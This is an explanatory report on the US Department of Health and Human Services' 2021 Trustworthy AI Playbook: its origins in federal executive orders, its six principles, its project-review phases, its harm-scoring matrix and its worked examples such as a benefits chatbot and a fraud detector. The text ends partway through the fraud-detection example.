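# The HHS Trustworthy AI Playbook of 2021

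## What is the playbook, and why did HHS write it?

The Trustworthy AI Playbook is guidance on artificial intelligence that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote for its own managers. It explains how to apply federal principles for trustworthy AI to the systems the department builds, buys and runs, from first idea to retirement. The full text, HHS's *Trustworthy AI (TAI) Playbook* (2021), is 109 slides long and dated September 2021. It came from the department's Office of the Chief AI Officer (OCAIO).

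HHS includes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). It calls such agencies operating divisions and its headquarters offices staff divisions. HHS says it "touches the lives of nearly all Americans". According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2021), it regulates the health industry, pays for health care, and gives out more grants than any other federal agency. The playbook's sample cases include AI systems that could answer callers' questions about a benefits claim, flag a medical bill as fraudulent, or pick out areas for a public health campaign. A mistake by any of these systems would affect members of the public.

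OCAIO said it wrote the playbook because wider use of AI brings new risks along with new value. It sorted the risks into four kinds: loss of public trust, breaches of security and privacy, legal trouble, and disruption of the department's work. Its example of legal trouble is a benefits system that discriminates against a protected group because its training data was biased. The playbook was also a response to instructions from the White House.

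### The orders from the White House

President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on February 11, 2019. The order focused mainly on the country's scientific and economic lead, but it also described public trust as necessary for getting the full benefit of AI. It required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs federal agencies, to write a memorandum on how agencies should approach regulating AI.

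OMB issued that memorandum, M-21-06, on November 17, 2020 as *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020). It covers AI developed and used outside the federal government and expressly excludes the government's own use. Agencies should consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation is necessary, and they must not hold AI to "an impossibly high standard". Where a rule's costs would exceed its benefits, OMB suggested alternatives such as guidance, pilot programs and voluntary standards, and it mentioned playbooks written with industry as one example. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Finalizes AI Regulatory Framework and Directs Agencies to Develop Plans* (2020) described the approach as "light-touch". A commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, called the scope reasonable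 but raised concerns about the long-term effect on AI regulation.

Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed on December 3, 2020, set nine principles for the government's own AI, ranging from lawfulness to accountability, and stated that agencies "shall adhere" to them (Federal Register, 2020). The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies already had their own principles, so the order's were for other federal agencies.

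It also required each agency to compile an inventory of its AI use cases, meaning AI systems as applied to particular tasks. Agencies had to do this within 180 days of a council of federal chief information officers issuing instructions, then repeat it every year and publish the results as far as practicable. While compiling the inventory, an agency had to check its existing systems against the order, and within another 120 days it needed a plan to fix or retire any that did not comply. Agencies were to "strive" to meet the deadline for carrying out those plans, subject to the resources they had.

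The order did not cover national security systems, AI inside common commercial products such as word processors, or research and development. The research exemption matters a good deal at HHS because NIH funds and conducts AI research. The principles were meant only to "inform" research that might lead to future government applications.

Both documents apply to HHS. EO 13960 covers AI that the department uses itself, such as a chatbot that CMS runs for its callers. M-21-06 covers AI that the department regulates, such as diagnostic software that a company sells to hospitals and the FDA regulates as a medical device. OCAIO wrote the playbook to serve both purposes, but the chapter on the department's own AI takes up 44 slides, while the chapter on AI outside government takes up four, with an appendix on the statutes under which HHS may regulate. M-21-06 did not require HHS to write a playbook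 for its own project managers, so EO 13960 better explains why most of the playbook exists.

### The AI strategy and the new office

HHS had begun work on AI policy before either document came out. In Nextgov's *HHS Makes Strategic Moves to Achieve Ultimate ‘Artificial Intelligence Ambition’* (2021), the department's first chief AI officer, Oki Mek, described planning that started in 2019 and meetings and workshops through 2020. Participants often asked for a single strategy for the whole department. The Secretary's immediate office and the Office of the Chief Information Officer then drafted one. Mek released the seven-page strategy in a LinkedIn post on January 24, 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS releases AI strategy, establishes AI council*. President Biden had taken office four days earlier, so HHS issued the later playbook under his administration to carry out a Trump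 order.

The strategy created an AI Council of division representatives and a community of practice for staff who work with AI. It focused on four areas: a workforce ready for AI, health research and innovation, shared tools, and ethical, trustworthy use. Under the last, HHS promised to "translate federal directives outlined in Executive Order 13960" for its divisions. Two days after the strategy's release, Nextgov reported that the AI office planned to produce a standard framework for trustworthy AI to comply with the presidential orders, and the playbook appears to be that framework.

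EO 13960 gave every agency 30 days to name an official responsible for the principles. Mek's official biography, GovExec's *Oki Mek*, dates the assignment to December 14, 2020, eleven days after the order, and calls Mek the first chief AI officer in the federal government. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, also gives December. The news came out a month later, which is probably why GovWin's *HHS Releases AI Strategy* (2021) gives January 15, 2021. Mek had previously been technology chief of the department's acquisition division and a senior adviser to its chief information officer, Perryn Ashmore.

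Ashmore explained in Nextgov's *HHS Names First Ever Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2021) that Mek would lead work on the annual inventory, represent HHS on interagency bodies and review existing AI systems for consistency with the order. The office seems to have started a little after the appointment, in about March 2021, since FedScoop's *HHS launches AI website with 2022 priorities* called it ten months old in January 2022. It belonged to the Office of the Chief Information Officer, so the playbook came from the department's technology management rather than its lawyers or health regulators.

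### How OCAIO wrote it

Mek publicly described the unfinished playbook on July 29, 2021, at an event that GovCIO Media covered in *HHS Developing Playbook to Overcome Artificial Intelligence Adoption Challenges*. Mek wanted to warn teams about obstacles, especially the difficulty of getting data, because health records are so heavily regulated. Cleaning the data was another concern. The playbook would also define AI and its types, since Mek thought the term was as broad as "IT". It would guide readers through security policy and privacy laws such as HIPAA, the main federal law on health records. Mek also hoped for a "capability maturity model", a scale for measuring an organization's progress.

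The finished document matches this only in part. It has the definitions and a good deal on privacy and security, but no maturity model and no chapter on how to obtain data. By September the emphasis had moved toward the principles of EO 13960 and the risks of failing to meet them, although Mek still presented the playbook as a way to make more projects succeed.

In the playbook HHS thanks eleven people from seven divisions for supporting its "development and review":

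| Division | Contributors |
|---|---|
| Administration for Children and Families (ACF) | Joshua Williams |
| CDC | Alan Sim, Brian Lee |
| CMS | Andrés Colón, Rick Lee |
| FDA | Andreas Schick |
| Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) | Satish Gorrela, Daniel Duplantier |
| Office of Inspector General (OIG) | Renata Miskell |
| Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC) | Stephen Konya, Kathryn Marchesini |

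The acknowledgment does not distinguish those who drafted text from those who commented on it, and it names nobody at OCAIO apart from Mek, whose message opens the document. NIH is missing from the list, which is a little surprising because the strategy had cited NIH's work on biomedical images as an example of AI at HHS. The AI Council can't have had much part in the drafting, because it held its first regular meeting only around October 2021.

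### Release

HHS published the playbook later than the date on its cover. The latest dated source it cites is from July 2021, which fits a text finished in September, but the press reported its release only when HHS opened a public website on AI. FedScoop wrote that the site, which featured the playbook, had gone up "on Monday", and referred to 2022 as the current year. GovCIO Media's *HHS Releases Trustworthy AI Playbook, Website* (Harris, 2022) appeared on Tuesday, January 11, so the Monday was January 3 or, more likely, January 10. Mek presented the playbook at a public ONC event on January 14 (ONC, 2022).

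It is less clear how much of the playbook the public could read at that point. HHS also produced a shorter version, *Trustworthy AI (TAI) Playbook: Executive Summary* (2021), which directs readers to the OCAIO intranet for the full one. The summary leaves out the sample use cases and the risk review checklists, which are among the most practical parts. GovCIO Media described sample cases on document processing, billing fraud and chatbots in January 2022, so its reporter had probably seen the full text by then. The Digital Government Hub, an online library of public-sector material, had a copy of the playbook by August 2023. UCSF's *Short summary of Trustworthy AI Principles* (2024), a one-page digest from the University of California, San Francisco, gives an address on the department's public site and the date January 22, 2024. The full text was therefore public by August 2023 at the latest,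 and possibly from the start.

In the post announcing the release, Mek wrote that "about 85% of AI projects fail" and that the playbook would help more of them succeed. Mek attributed the figure to "many studies" without naming one, and FedScoop misreported it as an 85% success rate. Mek left HHS on February 26, 2022, about seven weeks after the release, according to *HHS taps new CIO as AI chief departs* in Becker's Hospital Review.

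### Legal standing and readers

OCAIO states that the playbook is neither "a formal policy or standard" nor an exhaustive guide to building AI. Divisions "are encouraged" to assess their existing systems against its principles and to review the playbook carefully before they introduce new systems. But OCAIO says on the same slide that agencies "must follow" the nine principles of EO 13960.

The President's order requires HHS to follow the nine principles, whether or not a playbook exists. The playbook condenses the nine into six and is OCAIO's suggestion for how to meet that requirement. A division could set the playbook aside without breaking any rule, but it would still have to satisfy the order in some other way.

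The order itself also had limited force. It created no right enforceable against the government in court, so a person harmed by an HHS system could not sue the department for ignoring the nine principles. It also left the detailed policy to later guidance from OMB. In the meantime, compliance depended mostly on executive branch officials and on whatever the public could learn from the inventories.

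Some steps in the playbook are nonetheless mandatory because other rules require them. A separate 2019 HHS policy requires a team whose system collects personal health information to keep its privacy impact assessment up to date, and civil rights law prohibits discrimination. HHS lists these obligations alongside OCAIO's own suggestions, often in the same bulleted list, so a manager has to look up the policy or statute behind each step to know which ones are optional.

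OCAIO gave the playbook four objectives:

- to promote understanding of the principles in EO 13960;
- to provide guidance on applying them throughout the life of an AI system;
- to collect federal and outside resources on the subject in one place;
- to serve as a framework for future HHS policies on acquiring, developing and using AI.

The last objective helps explain the cautious wording. Mek called the playbook "an initial step", and OCAIO expected formal policy to follow.

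OCAIO wrote the playbook for agency leaders and for program and project managers. It is meant to help leaders write policies for their own divisions and judge the risks of new investments in AI. Managers can use it to put the principles into the business requirements for a system, brief a team before it starts to build, and watch for risks throughout the project. OCAIO recognized that the people who operate AI systems would also need to understand the principles, but they were not its main audience. Leaders who want only a basic grasp can stop after the chapters on what AI is and what the principles are. The longer chapter on the department's own systems is for people with a project in hand, who are meant to read it before they begin and return to the relevant part at each phase.

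## What does the playbook mean by trustworthy AI?

HHS took its general definition of trustworthy AI from Executive Order 13960. Under that definition, AI is trustworthy if an agency designs, buys and uses it in a way that fosters public confidence and protects privacy, civil rights, civil liberties and "American values". That is too general to guide a project, so HHS's Office of the Chief AI Officer (OCAIO) added a test for what counts as AI and six principles for judging whether AI is trustworthy.

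### What counts as AI

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) used the definition in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, an annual defense law, as "a reference point". HHS turned that definition into five questions. A manager should consider whether the system:

- works in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or learns from data;
- handles tasks that call for humanlike perception, thinking, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
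- thinks or acts like a human, for example by means of a neural network;
- approximates a cognitive task with a set of techniques such as machine learning;
- acts rationally, as a software agent or robot that perceives, plans and acts to reach goals.

HHS calls the questions a guide and does not say how many "yes" answers make a system AI. Some of the questions are very broad on their own. An ordinary scheduling program does a kind of planning, for example, though few people would call it AI. The playbook also leaves out the order's exemptions for research and common commercial products, so a team with a research model could answer "yes" to all five questions without learning from the playbook that the order does not directly apply to the model.

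HHS then distinguishes AI methods, solutions and use cases. A method is a technique, such as speech recognition. A solution combines one or more methods to do a job, and a use case is that solution applied to a task. The playbook's example is a call center bot that answers questions about benefits claims. The bot uses speech recognition to make out the caller's words, natural language understanding to interpret the question, and natural language generation to compose a reply. It then speaks the reply. HHS also labels this last step speech recognition, although the usual term is speech synthesis.

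HHS lists six ways the bot could fail, and they cover all three levels. Three are faults in the methods: the speech recognition cannot handle the dialects of non-native speakers, it does not work for hard-of-hearing callers, or the generated answers explain too little. Two concern the solution as a whole. Its data may be outdated because new legislation has changed a policy, or an attacker may exploit weak security and cause a leak of private data. The sixth is in the use case, because the agency wants the bot to reduce the number of claims it pays. Better software would not fix that problem, so managers have to judge a system's purpose as well.

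Each method also has a typical concern. Computer vision, for example, needs training data that represents the patients it will serve. HHS says machine learning "should be bias-free", which is stricter than its later advice. One of its review checklists covers whether a team has documented and justified any decision to accept bias in a model.

### The six principles

HHS defines each principle in a sentence and illustrates it with sample cases, most of them hypothetical uses of AI in health care.

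| Principle | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fair/impartial | Checks by people inside and outside the organization, so that the system treats everyone equitably | A tool that picks areas for public health outreach should learn from data that represents the whole target population |
| Transparent/explainable | People can understand how the system uses their data and reaches decisions, and can inspect its algorithms | An organization that matches patients to clinical trials with AI should be able to explain the matches to patients, providers and researchers |
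| Responsible/accountable | Policies say who answers for each aspect of the system, from initiation to decommissioning | If a medical device misses a patient's macular degeneration, staff should know who must respond |
| Safe/secure | Protection from risks, including cyberattacks, that could cause physical or digital harm | Software that reads handwritten medical records needs encryption and user authentication |
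| Privacy | No use of data beyond its stated purpose, and approval from the data's owner or steward | A team needs patients' consent before it uses phone data on Parkinson's symptoms to build a model that gives them advice |
| Robust/reliable | The ability to learn from humans and other systems, with accurate outputs that fit the original design | Staff should monitor a precision medicine tool for changes in its data that could lead to misdiagnoses |

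The list came from the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte. HHS cites the firm's Trustworthy AI framework as the source for its overview, and Deloitte's *Trustworthy AI—on a + note* has the same six headings. Deloitte (2020) announced the framework in August, but Beena Ammanath (2019) had described it for the firm the previous December in *Trust at the center*.

Some of HHS's wording is almost identical to Ammanath's. Both want checks that ensure "equitable application across all participants". Both also make the ability to learn from humans and other systems part of reliability, which is odd because a diagnostic model that its developer never retrains could be very reliable and still fail this requirement. Ammanath described such learning as central to AI's promise but also a new source of risk, and HHS left that warning out of its definition.

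HHS adapted Deloitte's list for government. It replaced "consumers" with individuals, groups and entities, softened "must" to "should", and added the approval of a data owner or steward. Deloitte's statement that consumers should be able to opt in or out of sharing data became a question for project teams to consider.

OCAIO seems to have taken an existing list of six principles and sorted the order's nine into it, although HHS presents the six as condensed from the nine. Deloitte had its six almost a year before Trump signed the order, and it has also presented the framework to government agencies. This does not show that Deloitte wrote the playbook, and the contributors HHS thanks all represent HHS divisions.

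### How well the nine fit into the six

The table gives the order's principles and the match that HHS chose for each. HHS printed the same mapping in the playbook's executive summary.

| EO 13960 principle | What the order asks of agencies | Playbook principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lawful and respectful of our Nation's values | Obey the Constitution and other law, including law on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | Fair/impartial |
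| 2. Purposeful and performance-driven | Seek uses whose benefits significantly outweigh risks that the agency can assess and manage | Robust/reliable |
| 3. Accurate, reliable, and effective | Use AI only in ways consistent with its training | Robust/reliable |
| 4. Safe, secure, and resilient | Protect AI from vulnerabilities, manipulation and other attacks | Safe/secure; privacy |
| 5. Understandable | Make operations and outcomes clear enough to experts, users and others | Transparent/explainable |
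| 6. Responsible and traceable | Define human roles and document the system | Responsible/accountable |
| 7. Regularly monitored | Test systems against the principles and keep means to shut down those that fail | Responsible/accountable |
| 8. Transparent | Disclose relevant information to Congress, the public and others | Transparent/explainable |
| 9. Accountable | Enforce and audit safeguards, and train staff | Responsible/accountable |

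Privacy is the weakest match in the table. The Trump administration named it under lawfulness, alongside civil rights and civil liberties, and did not mention it under "Safe, Secure, and Resilient". A secure system can still violate privacy, for example if an agency encrypts its records but uses them for a purpose nobody agreed to. The playbook's definition of privacy rules out such use, and HHS tells teams to check that their systems comply with privacy law. Managers will therefore get better advice from the full text than from the table.

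HHS matched the order's principle of lawfulness only to fairness, but the principle covers all the law that agencies must obey, not just discrimination law. Constitutional due process, for instance, can require an agency to give people notice and a hearing before it cuts off their benefits. HHS does suggest a way for people to contest an AI system's decision "if needed", but it presents this as a feedback mechanism under transparency rather than a legal duty. The playbook mentions the Constitution only in the appendix that reprints the nine principles.

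The order calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI that behaves inconsistently with its intended use or with the order, but HHS only partly carries this requirement into its guidance. It reprints the sentence in an appendix. In the main chapters, it tells teams to consider retiring a system that is no longer relevant or cost-effective, and it lists pausing or retirement as a possible result of the yearly review. One cautionary example describes officials who are slow to take a malfunctioning system offline while it emails out confidential data. However, no step tells a team to build a shutdown mechanism or test that it works. HHS also lists "human-out-of-the-loop" as one of three levels of supervision, in which the AI has full control and no human can override it. An agency might still be able to switch such a system off, but HHS does not remind readers that the order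 requires a way to do so.

The playbook also weakens the order's condition on benefits. The order calls for benefits that "significantly outweigh" the risks, while the playbook's first review requires only that they outweigh the risks and justify the investment.

HHS also mapped its six principles to M-21-06. It matched seven of the memorandum's ten principles to specific HHS principles and treated the other three (public trust, flexibility and interagency coordination) as relevant to all six.

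### Health spending as a proxy for health need

The fairness example that HHS uses most often is about choosing what a model should predict. Suppose a health system wants AI to find patients who need extra care. It has no direct measure of need, so it trains the model to predict spending. But Black patients tend to spend less than White patients with the same needs, so the model underestimates how much care they need. HHS uses this example or a close variant in its discussions of public trust, the fairness principle, medical triage and the sources of bias.

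The best-known evidence comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to select patients for a program of extra care. Their sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm predicted each patient's future costs without using race as an input, and the hospital automatically considered patients for the program if their scores reached the 97th percentile.

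The researchers then compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. More representative data would not have solved it either, because the target was poorly chosen. HHS therefore tells teams to ask whether the target is "a faithful translation of the business objectives". The playbook cites a 2021 guide to algorithmic bias by Obermeyer and others rather than the original study.

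### Does an explainable model have to be less accurate?

HHS warns that its principles can conflict, and it devotes a slide to the conflict between explainability and accuracy. It says that models that are easier to interpret "tend to have less predictive power". A person can follow a small decision tree, a series of simple questions, but not the many learned weights in a neural network. HHS illustrates the tradeoff with a diagram based on work at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. It adds that the right balance depends on the harm an error could do. An organization might put accuracy first in a public system that diagnoses patients, while accuracy may matter less in one that streamlines internal paperwork.

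The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Rudin argued that people most need models they can understand when the stakes are high, and called it a "myth" that such models are necessarily less accurate. When the data is structured and its variables are meaningful, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Rudin also criticized a chart of the tradeoff from the same DARPA program because it was not based on data and its axes had no units.

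Some of Rudin's evidence came from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again, which is easier with a model that people can read. Rudin also pointed to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model based on age and past crimes was just as accurate.

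In the playbook, HHS suggests explaining complex models with tools such as LIME, which feeds a model altered inputs and trains a simpler model on the resulting predictions. Rudin argued that these explanations can't be completely faithful, because if the simpler model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. An explanation might attribute a predicted arrest to a person's race when the model used age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

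Other researchers assume some loss of accuracy. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) describes a tradeoff for linear models, where interpretability often means sparsity, or using only a few variables. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues accepted that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity but found no evidence of a general tradeoff with interpretability. The dispute is therefore partly about definitions, since a model with very few variables will usually lose some accuracy, but a larger model that people can still follow may not.

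Recent tests have had mixed results:

- *XNNTab* (2025) introduced an interpretable neural network that matched the black-box models on some datasets and did slightly worse than the best of them on another. It also beat older interpretable models on nearly every dataset, which suggests that those models had been giving up some accuracy.
- In a hospital study, *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025), the black box scored highest, but an interpretable model still improved substantially on the hospital's existing tool.
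- *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found a cost in computing: models that optimize for sparsity took significantly longer to train. It also noted that systematic evaluations of interpretable models remain scarce.

HHS was right that a simple model can be less accurate than a complex one, but a team should not assume that it will be. Rudin's case is strongest for structured data, such as claims and billing records. A team could train both kinds of model on the same records and compare their accuracy. HHS tells teams to justify using a less explainable model but does not specifically ask for this comparison.

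### AI outside government

In the playbook's last chapter, HHS turns the six principles into questions for divisions that are considering rules on private-sector AI. For fairness, a division should ask whether AI in its field could discriminate, and it might require bias reviews. For transparency, it should ask how open algorithms should be to inspection, and it might require disclosures from companies. The other sample rules are traceability or credentialing requirements, minimum security controls, removal of identifying details from health information, and thresholds for a model's performance. HHS does not propose specific thresholds or name products that need new rules.

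The chapter also summarizes four alternatives to regulation from M-21-06:

- Pilot programs and experiments, such as hackathons, research grants that incorporate the principles, and waivers of grant rules for specific AI applications.
- Voluntary standards, including the use of private-sector programs that check whether products conform to a standard before an agency proposes its own.
- Wider access to federal data and models, with anonymized individual records in place of totals where possible.
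- Public communication about the risks and benefits of AI and the lessons of pilot programs.

HHS cites a survey of 250 industry leaders by Deloitte and a technology group at the US Chamber of Commerce to show support for government action. Of those surveyed, 83% agreed that government investment could enable trustworthy AI to at least some extent. The survey did not cover patients, and support for investment is weak evidence of whether people want regulation.

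An appendix lists eleven statutes that may give HHS authority over AI. Five prohibit discrimination in programs that receive federal money: Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, Title IX of the Education Amendments, the Age Discrimination Act, and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. HHS can enforce these against AI only where a system causes unlawful discrimination. The Public Health Service Act lets the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT set standards and certify software that exchanges health information. The FDA's authority over medical devices comes from the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the Safe Medical Devices Act, and the Mammography Quality Standards Act. HHS describes the remaining two statutes, which cover confidential statistical data and breaches of health records, as indirect sources of authority.

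HHS made a significant error in the list by putting the name and citation of Title IX above its description of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The citation given for the FDA's main device law therefore leads to a ban on sex discrimination in education. HHS also omitted the Social Security Act, the basis for Medicare and Medicaid, even though CMS could influence private AI through what it pays for and the conditions it sets for hospitals.

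## What does it tell a project team to do?

HHS divides an AI project into four phases and asks for a review in each. Every review can end in approval, conditional approval or refusal.

| Phase | Stages in HHS's IT framework | Review | What leaders decide | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation and concept | Initiation; concept | Business case | Is AI the right tool, and is it worth the cost? | Hold or abandon the project |
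| Research and design | Planning; requirements analysis; design | Initial risk | Has the team found the model's risks and set requirements for testing? | Redesign, hold or discard the model |
| Develop, train and deploy | Development; test; implementation | Risk validation | Has the model met those requirements? | Hold or retire the model |
| Operate and maintain | Operations and maintenance; disposition | Routine, at least once a year | Is the model still fit for its purpose? | Pause or retire the model |

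The ten stages in the second column come from HHS's *Enterprise Performance Life Cycle Framework* (2012), the department's method for running any IT project. The framework already had reviews between stages, with much the same outcomes as the playbook's, and HHS's *Policy for Information Technology (IT) Enterprise Performance Life Cycle (EPLC)* (2016) makes the framework mandatory. AI teams therefore already had to go through those reviews, and the playbook adds questions about AI to ask along the way.

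The playbook is vaguer than the IT framework about who decides. Under the framework, specialists in areas such as security, budget and records check the team's documents, and a governance body makes the decision, although it can delegate most reviews to the project manager. The playbook assigns the reviews to "leaders" without specifying which ones. But the playbook is stricter about conditional approval. The framework lets a project advance with unfinished work, as long as that work has due dates. In the playbook's first three reviews, the team has to make any required changes before moving on.

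### From proposal to retirement

In the first phase, before funding, the team estimates costs and benefits in dollars, compares AI with other ways to solve the problem, and checks its division's inventory for a system it could reuse. The team also considers what the model might predict. HHS warns that missed appointments, like health spending, can be a biased target. HHS also suggests having more than one data scientist, so that someone can check the code.

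During research and design, the team documents where its data comes from, looks for errors and bias, chooses an AI method and records the assumptions behind it. It also works out how attackers might target the model. At the initial risk review, leaders check whether the people who will use the system can understand this documentation. They also decide which tests the model must pass.

The team then cleans the data and builds and tests the model. HHS describes three kinds of performance test: stress tests under unusual conditions, sensitivity tests that change the inputs to see whether the outputs change as expected, and backtests on historical data. The team should also simulate attacks on its own model. HHS sets no minimum scores, so the rigor of the risk validation review depends on the requirements that leaders approved earlier.

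A benefits chatbot illustrates the last phase. A year after the chatbot launches, Congress changes how the agency distributes benefits, and customers have many more questions. The team updates the chatbot through a formal change process, tests again for fairness, and reviews the privacy assessment. At the yearly review, leaders should also ask whether an auditor could tell which version of a system was running at any time. This would matter if, say, someone appealed a decision that an older version had influenced.

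### Buying, building or both

Many of these steps assume that the team can see inside the model, which is often not true of a commercial product. HHS therefore distinguishes three approaches:

- **Buy:** The agency uses a vendor's pre-trained algorithm with little customization. It knows less about the training data and may need to do extra testing of its own. It also has less flexibility after deployment, so it must get its requirements right when it buys.
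- **Build:** The agency develops custom algorithms. It has more control over training and testing, but it needs experienced data scientists and may have to spend more time on design.
- **Hybrid:** The agency customizes a vendor's algorithm and develops some of its own. It has to check the vendor's documentation and supervise its own developers.

When an agency buys a system, HHS recommends a contract that gives the agency access to data, design documents and test results. This is probably the most important advice for buyers, since an agency has much less leverage once it has signed. HHS does not explain what to do if a vendor refuses.

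### The main controls

HHS wants two named people to be responsible for a system. The sponsor, who must be a federal employee, answers for compliance and oversees access. The custodian manages the system from day to day and can be a contractor. Both have to reconfirm their responsibility at set intervals, and the agency should repeat the process whenever one of them leaves. HHS gives the example of a tool that identifies people at risk of type 2 diabetes. A user notices a problem with its recommendations but has nobody to contact, because the team never assigned a sponsor or custodian.

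Two other controls are standard for federal IT. A privacy impact assessment describes what personal information a system collects, why, and who will receive it. The team drafts one in the first phase and has its division's senior privacy official approve it before launch. It then updates the assessment at least every three years and after any major change. An authority to operate is formal permission to run a system, granted after a security check. The IT framework already listed both as deliverables.

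Fairness metrics are newer. The team chooses them during design, applies them during testing and keeps applying them after launch. HHS lists 17 metrics, including these:

- The *four-fifths rule* compares how often a system selects people from different groups. If it approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the ratio is 0.75, which is below four-fifths and may indicate discrimination.
- The *equal opportunity difference* compares how often the system correctly identifies true cases in each group. If it finds 90% of cancers in one group and 75% in another, the difference is 15 percentage points.

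In one of HHS's examples, developers choose a metric for a cancer detection tool but never test against it, and the tool then misses more cancers among Pacific Islanders. HHS lets the team choose the metrics and mostly does not set acceptable values for them.

Independent testing means people outside the team verify the model's performance. HHS asks every team to consider it and strongly recommends it for systems whose errors could do a lot of harm. This is arguably weaker than the approach in the IT framework, which includes an independent assessment in its development stage, although the governance body can scale that assessment down. In one of the playbook's cautionary examples, a court holds an agency liable for biased fraud detection, partly because no outsider had validated the system.

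A model can also get worse after launch with no change to its code, because the data it receives no longer resembles its training data. HHS calls this data drift. The playbook tells the team to set acceptable limits for performance before launch and monitor the model against them. It also tells the team to consider in advance which results would justify retiring the system. Considering this early is sensible because managers may find it hard to give up on a system they have already paid for.

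### Scoring the potential harm

HHS rates systems by how much harm an error could do. It took the method from the *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021), by the General Services Administration and the Federal Chief Information Security Officer Council. They designed it for the narrower purpose of deciding whether a "digital worker", or software that does a task much as a human user would, needs its own identity on an agency's network.

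The team picks one option for each of six factors and adds up the points:

| Factor | Options and points |
|---|---|
| Human attendance | Attended 0; unattended 10 |
| Most sensitive data it can access | Public 0; ordinary agency data 5; personal or health information 55; critical data, data that could affect life or safety, or very large volumes of agency data 90 |
| Network access | None 0; internal or external 5; both 10 |
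| Impact of its output | Routine internal business 5; outside organizations or the public 25; health, safety or other critical matters 90 |
| System accounts | None 0; standard 10; one administrator account 35; several 40 |
| Action on its own insights | None 0; after human review 5; without human review 10 |

The lowest possible total is 5 and the highest is 250. The total gives the adverse impact level:

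| Score | Level | Possible effect of an error | What HHS attaches to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–35 | Low | Negligible | The system may not need a digital identity |
| 36–55 | Moderate | Minor or temporary | A digital identity; a sponsor and custodian who reconfirm yearly; possibly a service agreement between them |
| 56–90 | High | Serious or long-term | The same, with independent testing strongly recommended |
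| 91+ | Critical | Severe or catastrophic, including loss of life | The same as high, but the sponsor and custodian reconfirm every six months |

The level does not determine whether an agency may use the system, and it has less effect than in the original. HHS asks for the same routine review, at least once a year, at every level. In the original, the Federal CISO Council and GSA ask for ethics and bias reviews every year for high-impact systems and every six months for critical ones.

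The playbook includes a system that reads thousands of handwritten medical documents and flags anomalies for staff to review. HHS rates it "high" because it uses health information, external data and multiple systems, but does not show the points. A plausible calculation is:

1. It runs in the background without constant supervision (assumed): 10.
2. It reads patients' health information: 55.
3. It uses both internal and external networks (assumed from the external data and multiple systems): 10.
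4. Its output affects only routine internal work (assumed): 5.
5. It uses standard accounts (assumed): 10.
6. It notifies staff but takes no further action (assumed): 0.

The total is 90, which matches HHS's rating but is the highest score that still counts as "high", so two careful teams could easily disagree about the level. If a reviewer treated the notification as an action the system takes without human review, the total would be 100 and the level critical. The same would happen if the flags affected outside organizations, such as the clinics that sent the documents.

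HHS also tells teams to score "the most likely scenario", while the Federal CISO Council and GSA say the output factor measures the worst case. The difference could be large, since a wrong flag would most likely waste some staff time but at worst might leave a patient without treatment.

A system with access to personal or health information gets 55 points for data and at least 5 for output, so it is always rated at least "high". An unattended public chatbot that handles personal information gets 55 for data, 25 for output, 10 for running unattended and at least 5 for its internet connection. The total is at least 95, which is "critical", even if the chatbot only answers routine questions. That rating seems too high, since HHS describes the critical level in terms of catastrophic harm.

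The matrix can also rate a dangerous system too low. Suppose a clinician uses a tool on an isolated computer to suggest drug doses from public data. The tool gets 90 points because its output affects patients' health. It can get zero on every other factor, because the clinician attends it and it has no network connection, no system account and no power to act. A wrong dose could kill someone, but a total of 90 makes the tool "high" rather than "critical".

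The Federal CISO Council and GSA had closed this gap. Their appendix makes five of the options "triggers" that set a minimum level regardless of the total, and output that affects health or safety is automatically critical. HHS left the triggers out. Only the loss of the health and safety trigger can change a result, because the points for the other four options already guarantee their minimum levels. The gap is still narrow, since a connection to even one network would bring the dosing tool to 95. In HHS's version, the main difference between high and critical is how often the sponsor and custodian reconfirm their roles.

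### A fraud detector that meets its targets

HHS also describes an AI system that flags possible fraud in medical bills for an agency employee to investigate. Under the sample criteria, the model should catch more than 90% of fraudulent cases and wrongly flag less than 10% of honest ones. Even a model that meets both criteria could still produce a very large number of false alarms.

Suppose the agency receives a million claims and 1% of them are fraudulent. The 1% is an assumption for the sake of the calculation, as HHS gives no fraud rate. At exactly 90% and 10%, the results would be:

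| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest claims | 99,000 | 891,000 | 990,000 |
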